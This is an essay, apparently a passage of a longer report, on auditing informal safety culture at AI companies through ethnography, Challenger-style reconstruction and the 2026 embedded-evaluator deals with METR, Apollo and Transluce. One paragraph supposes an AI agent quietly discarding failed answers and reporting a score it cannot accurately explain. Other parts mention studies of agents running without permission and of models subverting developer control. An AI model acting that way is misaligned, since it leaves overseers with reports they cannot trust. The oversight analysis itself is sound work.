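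Before the yearly inspection, Walter toured the benches with a stick marked at 18 inches and had people move anything stored too high. Afterwards, people gradually moved the boxes back. Scientists also pipetted by mouth, which was against the rules, but nobody hid the pipettes because they didn't expect the inspectors to object.

The researchers conclude that experts follow a rule consistently when it protects something they already care about, and otherwise use their discretion. This is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular. The scientists themselves said what each practice protected, and they may have considered a practice essential to trust because everyone enforced it. A fairer test would first have people who had never seen the laboratory rate the hazards. Still, an auditor at an AI company could usefully ask which of the staff's own concerns each safety step serves, because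 staff are more likely to leave a form until just before the regulator visits if it serves only the regulator.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

An ethnographer can also study people who made their decisions years ago, if they left enough records. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, and hot gas had escaped. NASA managers had gone ahead with the launch despite engineers' warnings about the cold. A presidential commission reported schedule pressure and broken rules, and the public concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

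Vaughan believed this too and chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified to the commission. Vaughan also interviewed many of those involved, some repeatedly.

To establish misconduct, Vaughan needed to show that managers had broken rules, so she examined the three most controversial apparent violations in detail. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that all three actions had complied fully with NASA's rules. She abandoned the misconduct hypothesis and began reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, in chronological order, to see what each had meant to the people who made it. The result was *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a 500-page book that took almost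 ten years.

With the decisions in order, Vaughan could follow the normalisation of deviance step by step. The O-rings were not supposed to be damaged, but hot gas eroded them on some flights. Each time, engineers noticed a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time, engineers compared the damage with what they had accepted in the previous round instead of with the original design.

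Suppose a seal should show no damage, but tests suggest it will hold until the damage reaches 30 units (the numbers here are invented). A flight comes back with 10 units, and the engineers accept that as safe. Later flights come back with 12, 15, 18 and 22. Each is only two to four units worse than the last, so no single decision looks reckless, but the damage has now used up almost three-quarters of the margin.

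The evidence at NASA was mixed, which made the trend hard to see. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that a shuttle flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage exceeded what they had accepted, but in circumstances so unusual that they did not expect it to happen again. Other damage became so common that they took it as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted. Every mission had anomalies on many parts, so another one did not stand out. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, adds that the engineers who warned about the cold did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

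These findings should worry auditors who check whether a company follows its own procedures. NASA would have passed such an audit on the three decisions Vaughan examined. Following the rules made things worse, because it convinced staff that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

NASA had plenty of oversight too. Before each launch, it reviewed the engineering risks at four levels, in open and adversarial meetings. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so they ratified what the engineers had already accepted. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently, and it heard about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew that the O-rings suffered damage, so nobody had to hide it,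 but the way information moved through the organisation kept the overseers from seeing how serious the damage was.

An auditor at an AI company could look for the same drift by listing every time the company accepted an unexpected result and comparing each decision with its original standard. Some changes in a standard will be improvements, as Anthropic's new threshold for automated research was in some respects. But NASA's engineers also thought they had learned something each time, so the auditor would have to ask what evidence would have made the company return to the stricter standard.

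Vaughan knew the outcome, as did the investigators at Snorre A and Davis-Besse. Reading the decisions in order reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it. A better safeguard is to compare them with problems that NASA handled differently. NASA stopped flights to repair a cracked fuel duct to the main engine because the danger was clear. This suggests that managers were willing to delay for a definite fault but had difficulty with ambiguous ones.

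The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 seemed to confirm Vaughan's theory. Pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles for years, and NASA had again come to treat the damage as acceptable. The official investigation found few differences between the organisational causes of the Columbia and Challenger accidents. However, Vaughan worked for the investigation and wrote a chapter of its report, so its findings were not an independent test of her theory.

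### Managers who look for problems and managers who look for comfort

The laboratory study covers one group of about 40 people, and Vaughan's covers one line of decisions. Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service*, tried to cover a service with hundreds of organisations. They worked between 2010 and 2012, after a scandal at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where appalling care had gone uncorrected. (An NHS trust runs hospitals or other health services.) They wanted to know how far its failings existed elsewhere.

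The programme had seven parts. Researchers spent more than 650 hours observing wards, general practices and emergency departments. They held 197 interviews with people ranging from board members to front-line staff, and another 107 with senior figures in and around the service. They also surveyed 621 clinical teams and read 793 sets of minutes from the boards of 71 trusts. They identified 144 new practices in the minutes, all introduced by boards over 18 months. More than half were meant to raise productivity, and only 14 concerned safety.

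Almost everyone the researchers interviewed wanted to give good care, but managers differed in how they found out whether patients were getting it. Some did what the researchers call problem-sensing. They looked for weaknesses, made unannounced visits, shadowed staff or briefly swapped jobs with them, and were wary of congratulating themselves. When they found a problem, they often tried to fix the system as well as correct the person who had made the mistake.

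Comfort-seeking managers, who wanted reassurance, collected a narrow range of figures, worried about how the organisation looked to outsiders, and could dismiss critics as "whining". Some of their staff thought the point of collecting data was to have someone to blame. Front-line staff attributed problems to poor systems and too few people, while comfort-seeking managers tended to blame the front-line staff.

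This contrast is probably the study's most useful idea for an auditor, because it concerns what managers do with bad news rather than what they say about safety. But the researchers do not say how many organisations fell on each side, or whether two observers would have classified the same manager alike. They combined the seven parts through discussion, without a formal procedure, and printed little of the underlying evidence. The 650 hours of observation were also spread thinly, averaging about 93 hours for each of the seven case studies, or two to three working weeks.

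The same organisation can behave both ways. Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers in its Opus 4.6 survey, as a comfort-seeking manager would, but it also let METR publish a critical review. An auditor should therefore classify individual decisions rather than whole companies. The auditor could start by asking managers when they last looked for evidence that they were wrong and what they changed as a result.

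Dixon-Woods and Martin warn in *Organisational culture* that listening exercises and surprise visits, which look like problem-sensing, achieve nothing unless someone acts on what they uncover, and can do harm if staff see them as a performance. At Mid Staffordshire, managers neglected more than 900 reports that staff had submitted about understaffing and other safety concerns. An auditor can therefore conclude from a high number of reports only that staff are willing to submit them.

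### Whether an auditor could work this way

Time is the most obvious difficulty. Evans began her fieldwork in 2009, and the paper came out in 2021. An AI company could replace its models, its safety framework and most of its staff in much less time. An auditor could report sooner than an academic does, but a short stay could miss infrequent events. Suppose a safety concern conflicts with a launch date four times a year, at unpredictable moments. A full-time observer who stays for eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, has about a 43% chance of seeing no such conflict. The same observer could expect to see five or six in 17 months.

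Vaughan's approach avoids this problem, since an auditor can reconstruct last year's conflicts from messages, drafts and test results without having been there. An auditor on a short stay may do best to learn how the place works and then use that knowledge to interpret the records. But Vaughan had NASA's records only because a presidential commission had the power to demand them and later placed them in a public archive.

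People also behave differently when someone is watching. *Beyond the hospital infection control guidelines*, a study in intensive care units, acknowledges that observation can cause staff stress and resistance. The researchers tried to reduce this by telling staff they were looking for gaps and good practice, not problems with individuals. They argue that staff therefore had no reason to hide mistakes. An auditor can't honestly say the same, because finding problems is part of the job.

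A long stay helps because few people can keep up an act for months. A natural role also helps. An auditor at an AI company might learn to run an evaluation alongside a new employee and ask a beginner's questions. But Evans had no power to close the laboratory, and the inspectors who could close it saw tidy shelves. Staff will remember that even a friendly auditor's report could delay a product or lead to someone losing their job.

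*Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* points out that when someone withholds a concern, there is no behaviour to observe. An auditor in a release meeting, however patient, can't tell whether a silent researcher agrees or is afraid to speak. The auditor could ask each person privately afterwards what they had considered saying, which would at least give the auditor answers to compare with the minutes.

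Confidentiality is harder for an auditor than for an academic. Evans and Silbey could describe scientists breaking the coat rule because readers do not know which laboratory it was. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a false name would not hide which company was studied, and colleagues could identify a person from one anecdote. An academic can also promise not to report minor violations. An auditor who saw reviewers sign off results they hadn't read would have to report it, and after that reviewers would probably stop doing it in front of auditors. Different people might have to do the two jobs, with the ethnographer describing patterns to the auditor but keeping the field notes private. Both would have to agree beforehand on exceptions for serious danger, and tell staff what they were.

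Whoever controls what researchers publish can also weaken their findings. For a recent report on the risks of AI agents, METR let participating companies decide which non-public evidence it could disclose, but gave them no editorial control. That arrangement works better for test scores than for ethnography, where the evidence consists of incidents. If a company removed the spill, the email and the lecture from the laboratory study, readers would have to trust the researchers' claim that members enforced the log.

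An observer also needs to understand the work. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (Issues in Science and Technology), an American biosafety officer with 28 years' experience recalls a researcher who left part of a plague project off the official forms. The omission came to light only because someone asked the right questions, and the officer writes that it "takes experience to know what is not there". The officer's training had also covered who could shut down a laboratory in practice as well as in theory, a difference no organisation chart would show.

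An ethnographer without technical training could easily fail to notice that a test was missing at an AI company. But an experienced AI researcher might share the staff's assumptions and not question them, the weakness Schein identified in insiders. The two would do better together. The researcher could say whether a shortcut was dangerous, which Evans and Silbey could not establish by comparing practices with regulations, and the ethnographer could ask why everyone took the shortcut for granted.

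### When there is little to watch

The laboratory was unusually easy to observe. A coat signalled danger, scientists held hazardous vials high so that others would notice them, and colleagues sniffed the air for escaped chemicals. Much of the equivalent work at an AI company happens on screens. An observer in the office sees someone typing but misses the argument about whether to trust a test, which takes place in a chat channel, a shared document or a private message.

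Access to internal messages solves only part of this. Messages are in some ways better than field notes, because they have exact dates and do not change with hindsight. But staff who know that an auditor can read a channel may move a sensitive conversation to a call or a private chat. An ethnographer who spends time with them can learn where these conversations go, and can notice when a channel goes quiet just as a decision becomes difficult.

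Nobody could read all the messages that a large company produces. Gamwell and Surles (2026) discuss how ethnographers and AI can collaborate in business anthropology while keeping track of where material came from. A model could sort the messages and leave the ethnographer to interpret a selection. The model should preferably come from outside the company under examination, since the company's own model could make errors in the company's favour that an outsider would find hard to detect.

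The problem is different when an AI agent does the work. Suppose an agent runs an evaluation overnight, discards the answers that broke off early and reports a score in the morning. No colleague was there to see this or show concern. The log may record every step, which is more than an ethnographer could record about a person. An auditor can also ask the agent why it discarded the answers, but its explanation may not describe what caused it to do so.

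Informal practice remains, however, because people still write the agent's instructions, choose which of its results to check and decide when to overrule it. An ethnographer could sit beside the person who reads the morning's report and record whether they open the log, what makes them suspicious and how often they approve the result unread. Agents may even make some norms easier to audit, because an engineer may have to write down for an agent what a new colleague might pick up without being told, such as rerunning a test when answers break off. The auditor could then compare successive versions of the instructions and ask what prompted each change.

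### Research inside AI companies

No researcher appears to have published an independent ethnography of a current frontier AI company. The nearest academic work is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. Some interviewees worked at OpenAI, and others at universities and other companies. The thesis is now a historical source, since OpenAI's largest model when the interviews began was GPT-2.

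Shevlane studied how AI researchers' informal norms about sharing their work changed when people began to worry about misuse. Researchers expected one another to publish their models as well as their papers. In February 2019 OpenAI broke with this norm and released only a small version of GPT-2, because staff feared that people would use the full model to flood the internet with fake text. It planned to release larger versions gradually while watching for misuse. A few groups followed its example, but others released similar models, which undermined the plan. A company's informal restraint may achieve little if its competitors do not show the same restraint.

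The thesis also describes how NeurIPS, a major AI conference, turned a concern into a written requirement in 2020, when it asked researchers to discuss the possible social consequences of their work at the end of each paper. Most of the statements were poor, and the organisers relaxed the requirement the following year. Everyone could see whether a paper had a statement, but that did not show whether its authors had thought about those consequences.

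Shevlane acknowledges that this evidence is limited. The thesis does not analyse OpenAI as an organisation, partly because Shevlane lacked free access to what went on inside. Most of the researchers Shevlane emailed for an interview never replied, and those who did were probably more interested in AI risk than their colleagues. Some seemed to treat Shevlane almost as a journalist and became defensive.

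Journalists have had some access. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* describes Anthropic's researchers trying to work out what happens inside their models, and remarks that these black boxes sit "within larger black boxes". Good reporting can uncover what a company leaves out, as with the Slack channel about GPT-4o, but reporters rarely publish enough about whom they met and what they saw for a researcher to test their interpretation. METR's interviews at Anthropic were more systematic, but they concerned the speed of research, not how staff handle safety concerns.

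A company that admitted an ethnographer would risk criticism, but that need not end the relationship. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan recalls that NASA opened up to outsiders after the Columbia report and asked for advice on how to change, though by then it had lost a second shuttle. If no company volunteers, a study like Vaughan's may become possible through the courts or a public inquiry. The state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy could obtain much of what an ethnographer would need to reconstruct the GPT-4o decision, but other researchers could use the records only if they became public.

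## Evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026

Outside evaluators have gained some of the access an ethnographer would need. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let several groups work inside the companies, use some internal records and, in some cases, talk to staff. These groups went in mainly to study models, so they will learn about informal practice only incidentally, and how much they learn depends heavily on the terms each company set.

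### A checklist and one interview

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action a model takes on its own that contributes to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to review the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team gathered its evidence. From 20 August the team had an unredacted draft and a Slack channel shared with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic soon also shared a draft review by its own stress-testing team.

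METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions depended on, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had told METR everything about the model that researchers would consider essential. This is a good way to collect what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people would share if asked. But an official answer can be wrong without anyone lying. Anthropic first described one kind of pressure in its training as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report.

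To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call in Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. If one in five knowledgeable employees had known an answer was wrong, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of missing them.

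METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. This interferes with interviewing employees, because someone who has read the official answer can no longer give an independent one. An evaluator could avoid this by doing the interviews first and circulating the answers afterwards.

METR came close to asking about safety culture once, when it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage. That is weak reassurance, since many Boeing employees took their concerns to a manager and never used the formal reporting system. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because a company's claim to have found no incidents is more convincing if it has looked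 for them.

A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. It changed nothing.

### Four companies and a silent exit

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, including how its staff used and oversaw AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

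METR gained this editorial independence by giving up some accountability. A company could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any of its information for publication. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color".

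METR openly acknowledged that it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This policy is sensible for a report on what AI agents can do, but it would exclude much of the evidence about informal practice. An account of how one team handled a warning usually rests on one or two people's memories, and an editor focused on the model could easily treat it as incidental.

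The report also drew on an exercise in which an outside evaluator tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company. METR notes that an Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately. The evaluator got this access months before Anthropic had a public policy on it.

### The case for going inside

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthened the argument for admitting evaluators earlier. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also do harm while only the company's staff are using them.

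Apollo Research adds that a company's procedures, controls and norms often affect the risk as much as the model does. For example, it matters whether the company monitors every use of the model and how it responds to concerning behaviour. This is persuasive, because two companies running identical models would get the same result from a test of the model, even if one investigated every alarm the same day and the other left alarms in a queue for weeks.

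The companies had already made promises by then. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for evaluators with "employee-like access" who could verify that companies kept to their safety practices and commitments. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Both statements are imprecise. A new employee learns a team's norms by reading old message threads, asking nearby colleagues and being corrected, and a company could give an evaluator a desk and a laptop without allowing any of that.

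On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees, and "assess how a company operates". Their remit would therefore include informal practice. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with AI companies.

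Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessors can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems assessors find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

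Under Apollo's proposed design, an evaluator takes a developer's safety claims, tries to verify or falsify them, and then reports publicly. A company has less room to dismiss a bad result as subjective when the claim is definite, whereas the Dutch central bank's verdicts on boards were open to that objection. But claims, like questionnaires, cover only the topics someone chose in advance. If everyone at a company takes it for granted that only a proven fault can move a launch date, nobody will write that down as a claim to check.

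The method could still cover practice if companies made claims about what their staff do. For example, a company might claim that over the past year, a named manager answered every written safety objection to a release before that release went out. An evaluator could then look for unanswered objections.

### What Anthropic offered METR

Anthropic described its programme on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wrote that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Besides METR, Anthropic was working with Accenture and SecureBio, and it had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

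*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, internal tools and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

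Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. However, a bank cannot remove its inspectors, whereas METR came at Anthropic's invitation. Inspectors can also see a problem every week without recognising it, as happened at Davis-Besse.

The narrow categories improve on the terms of METR's assessment of research speed, which began in August. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report. Anthropic could still redact a lot by interpreting a category such as model architecture broadly, so METR's right to comment on each redaction may matter more than the list of categories.

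EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Observations of how people work are particularly hard to repeat, because a second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model but cannot hear a conversation that the first team overheard.

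### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four have quite different jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols, including for on-site security, conflicts of interest, disputes and conversations with employees.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the help.

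Apollo's and Transluce's arrangements with OpenAI are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

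| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI must approve, for six weeks from early December |
| Internal material | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results, and records of interventions and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
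| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others who approach it | Not mentioned in Transluce's summary of the terms |
| Company's control over publication | No veto; may require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | May request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | May request redaction of non-public information; Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
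| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something staff said | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published terms for evaluators who work inside the company. Google took part in METR's exercise in the spring, and by September its leaders were discussing an industry standards body with Anthropic and OpenAI. But a body that tests models before release would not need to see how staff work.

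Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well fulfill the accord, but says they fall short of Altman's stronger pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. He also credits OpenAI for choosing capable partners when nobody was forcing it to.

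Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a significant restriction because staff use these models before anyone outside does, and METR's spring report was about that use. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take complaints about access to the committee. A finding about an internal model could therefore reach people with authority over OpenAI, but the public would have no way to find out how they responded.

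### Publishing what staff say

Apollo works under an unusual rule, which Mowshowitz quotes from its announcement. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Asking for corroboration is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. The Dutch central bank also accepts a finding only when several methods support it. But the bank it is examining does not get to supply the missing support, whereas OpenAI controls one of the two ways to confirm what an employee said.

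The rule is likely to affect findings about people more than findings about models. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a new model flatters users and that testers warned a manager about it. Apollo can confirm the flattery by running the model, but for the warning it would need a written record or OpenAI's agreement. If the November terms had applied to the GPT-4o update, an evaluator could have shown that the model was sycophantic but might not have been able to publish that staff had noticed first.

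Apollo's right to disclose a refusal helps, though refusals will be hard for readers to interpret. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to 100 statements, 30 of which would embarrass the company. OpenAI refuses half of those, and also refuses a fifth of the harmless ones because it can't check them or considers them confidential. It has then refused 29 statements, 15 of them embarrassing. A refusal should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the probability that a statement is embarrassing from 30% to about 52%, which is a good reason to ask more questions before drawing a conclusion.

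Asking for an attestation also puts employees at risk, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only three people on the approved list work on a subject, their managers may be able to guess who spoke. After the autumn's dismissals, staff may well think about this before they answer.

One clear benefit of the approved list is that staff on it know they may talk to Apollo. The dismissed researchers had asked for clear rules of this kind. The difficulty is for employees who are not on the list. If one of them approaches Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Someone with a serious complaint about a manager would probably not want the company to know about the conversation before it started.

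Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews are important because staff "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

Slack matters because it hosts much of the arguing that an ethnographer would want to follow. OpenAI has good reasons not to open all of it to outsiders, since the channels presumably contain private information about employees and product details unrelated to the assessment. But it could let an evaluator search the channels of the teams that worked on one release, for the two weeks before its launch. The evaluator should choose the release, so that the company can't pick one that caused little argument.

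OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also told NPR that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI is right that no standards exist, and Anthropic had said much the same in September. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these limits, since Anthropic had no more guidance when it encouraged its staff to talk freely to METR a month earlier.

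### A dispute over scope

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing.

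OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected" models, training checkpoints and data for the first stage. That wording refers to more than one model but lets OpenAI decide how much to share, so it gives each side some support. The narrower reading would greatly weaken the assessment. Apollo is supposed to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Evidence from one part of one model's training could disprove such a claim but not establish it. If only one of ten stages had a fault, an evaluator who saw one stage at random would have a one in ten chance of finding it.

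Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access is insufficient to assess the claims. The memo comes from the same group as Von Arx's criticism, so it isn't independent confirmation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Apollo's willingness to complain publicly suggests that its right to describe its limits has some practical value. Other evaluators may find it harder to speak up. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, but the two have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on the pilot while OpenAI decides how much access to give it next.

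Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard cannot prevent the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator's current work. This pressure would be weaker if a company had to commit to the next round of access before seeing the report on the current one.

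### Which informal practices evaluators could find

Unwritten rules that staff could state if asked are the easiest of the four types of informal practice for these evaluators to learn. An evaluator who runs a company's tests on the company's equipment will soon break such a rule, and a colleague will explain it. Apollo should learn some of these rules in four months, and OpenAI would have little reason not to confirm, for example, that its testers rerun an evaluation when answers break off early. Transluce has only six weeks and may have fewer people to ask.

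Evaluators can also assess skilled judgement, because they are experts in similar work. Apollo could take 50 transcripts that OpenAI's staff had flagged and 50 that they had cleared, and have its own researchers rate all 100 without knowing which were which. Agreement would suggest that staff were not judging arbitrarily, though two groups with similar training could make the same mistakes. The attestation rule would not prevent this comparison, because it relies on records, but OpenAI would have to supply its staff's verdicts along with the transcripts. The comparison would also leave out any unrecorded hunches.

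All of these evaluators will probably miss assumptions that staff share without noticing. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models, including how evaluations go wrong. That expertise qualifies them to judge a test, but noticing what a group takes for granted is a different skill. Evaluators and staff also belong to the same small professional community. Apollo has done several joint research projects with OpenAI and may share some of the assumptions it would need to question. METR's team at Anthropic has a better chance of noticing such assumptions because its members can move around more freely and ask more people naive questions.

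The terms differ most in their effects when a habit contradicts the written rule. Suppose reviewers at OpenAI sign off a release before they have read the results. Apollo could publish this only if it had proof from records, or if someone on the approved list admitted it and OpenAI then confirmed it. Records showing a signature at 9.10 and results arriving at 9.40 would be enough proof. But release approvals are not among the four claims Apollo is testing, so it would probably have to make a special request for those records.

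At Anthropic, METR's researchers might find the same two times in the tools they use every day. On the terms Сизов reports, METR could publish the fact that a review was skipped, since this is neither customer data nor model architecture. Legal privilege might be an obstacle if Anthropic's lawyers had already investigated the lapse. Because staff know that METR can publish what it finds, those who skip a step may be less open with its researchers than with a colleague.

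## What laws and audit standards ask about safety culture

METR, Apollo and Transluce work inside AI companies under contracts each company negotiated for itself. A law or an audit standard could require every company to answer the same questions about how its staff work. As of December 2026, the most detailed set of such questions is only a proposal.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for independent auditors to use confidential information to check AI developers' safety claims and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if such audits became normal.

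The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It describes in general terms what each level can detect. The levels would support roughly these conclusions about informal practice.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude about informal practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months; written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff | Whether the company's documents agree with its stated policies |
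| 2. Moderate | At least several months; decision records, escalation logs and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | Whether staff followed the rules in the cases the auditor sampled, and some of the reasons when they didn't |
| 3. High | Several years; any relevant employee, and continuous access to internal messages about safety and security | How practice differs between teams and changes over time, including most deliberate corner-cutting |
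| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Whether anyone is actively hiding a practice, and whether separate teams describe the culture alike |

An auditor at the first level cannot detect "gaps between documentation and actual practice". METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was at this level. Brundage and colleagues recommend first-level audits as a minimum for all frontier AI and estimate that each would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

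The second level, at $1 million or more, is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies and the first at which an auditor could learn much about informal practice. Even then, the findings depend on which decisions the auditor examines. Suppose a company makes 20 release decisions in a year, counting minor updates, and reviewers sign four of them before reading the results. An auditor who examines five decisions chosen at random has a 28% chance of missing all four.

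Brundage and colleagues list assessing safety culture as one of the auditor's methods only at the third level, which they thought might be feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. A company could therefore meet their near-term goal without anyone formally assessing its culture.

The fourth level would add less to an assessment of informal practice than its name suggests, because most of the extra effort goes into catching deception, for example with logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. At NASA, nobody hid the damage to the O-rings, so perfect logs would have contained only properly approved decisions. The main gain would come from using several independent teams, because comparing their conclusions would show how far the result depends on who does the assessment.

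### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. They call this an abstraction error. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. A filter may also change after the auditor tests it. They therefore want auditors to examine a company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance together.

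The proposal's definition of governance includes informal habits. If staff mention "a culture of corner-cutting in specific areas" in interviews, the auditor has a clue about which safeguards may be weak and which documents to distrust. This is a modest use of evidence about culture and probably the most workable one, since the auditor doesn't have to grade the culture itself. If three engineers call the security review a formality, the auditor can check how long each of the last ten reviews took. The proposal also lists casual conversations, attendance at meetings and approval emails as possible sources.

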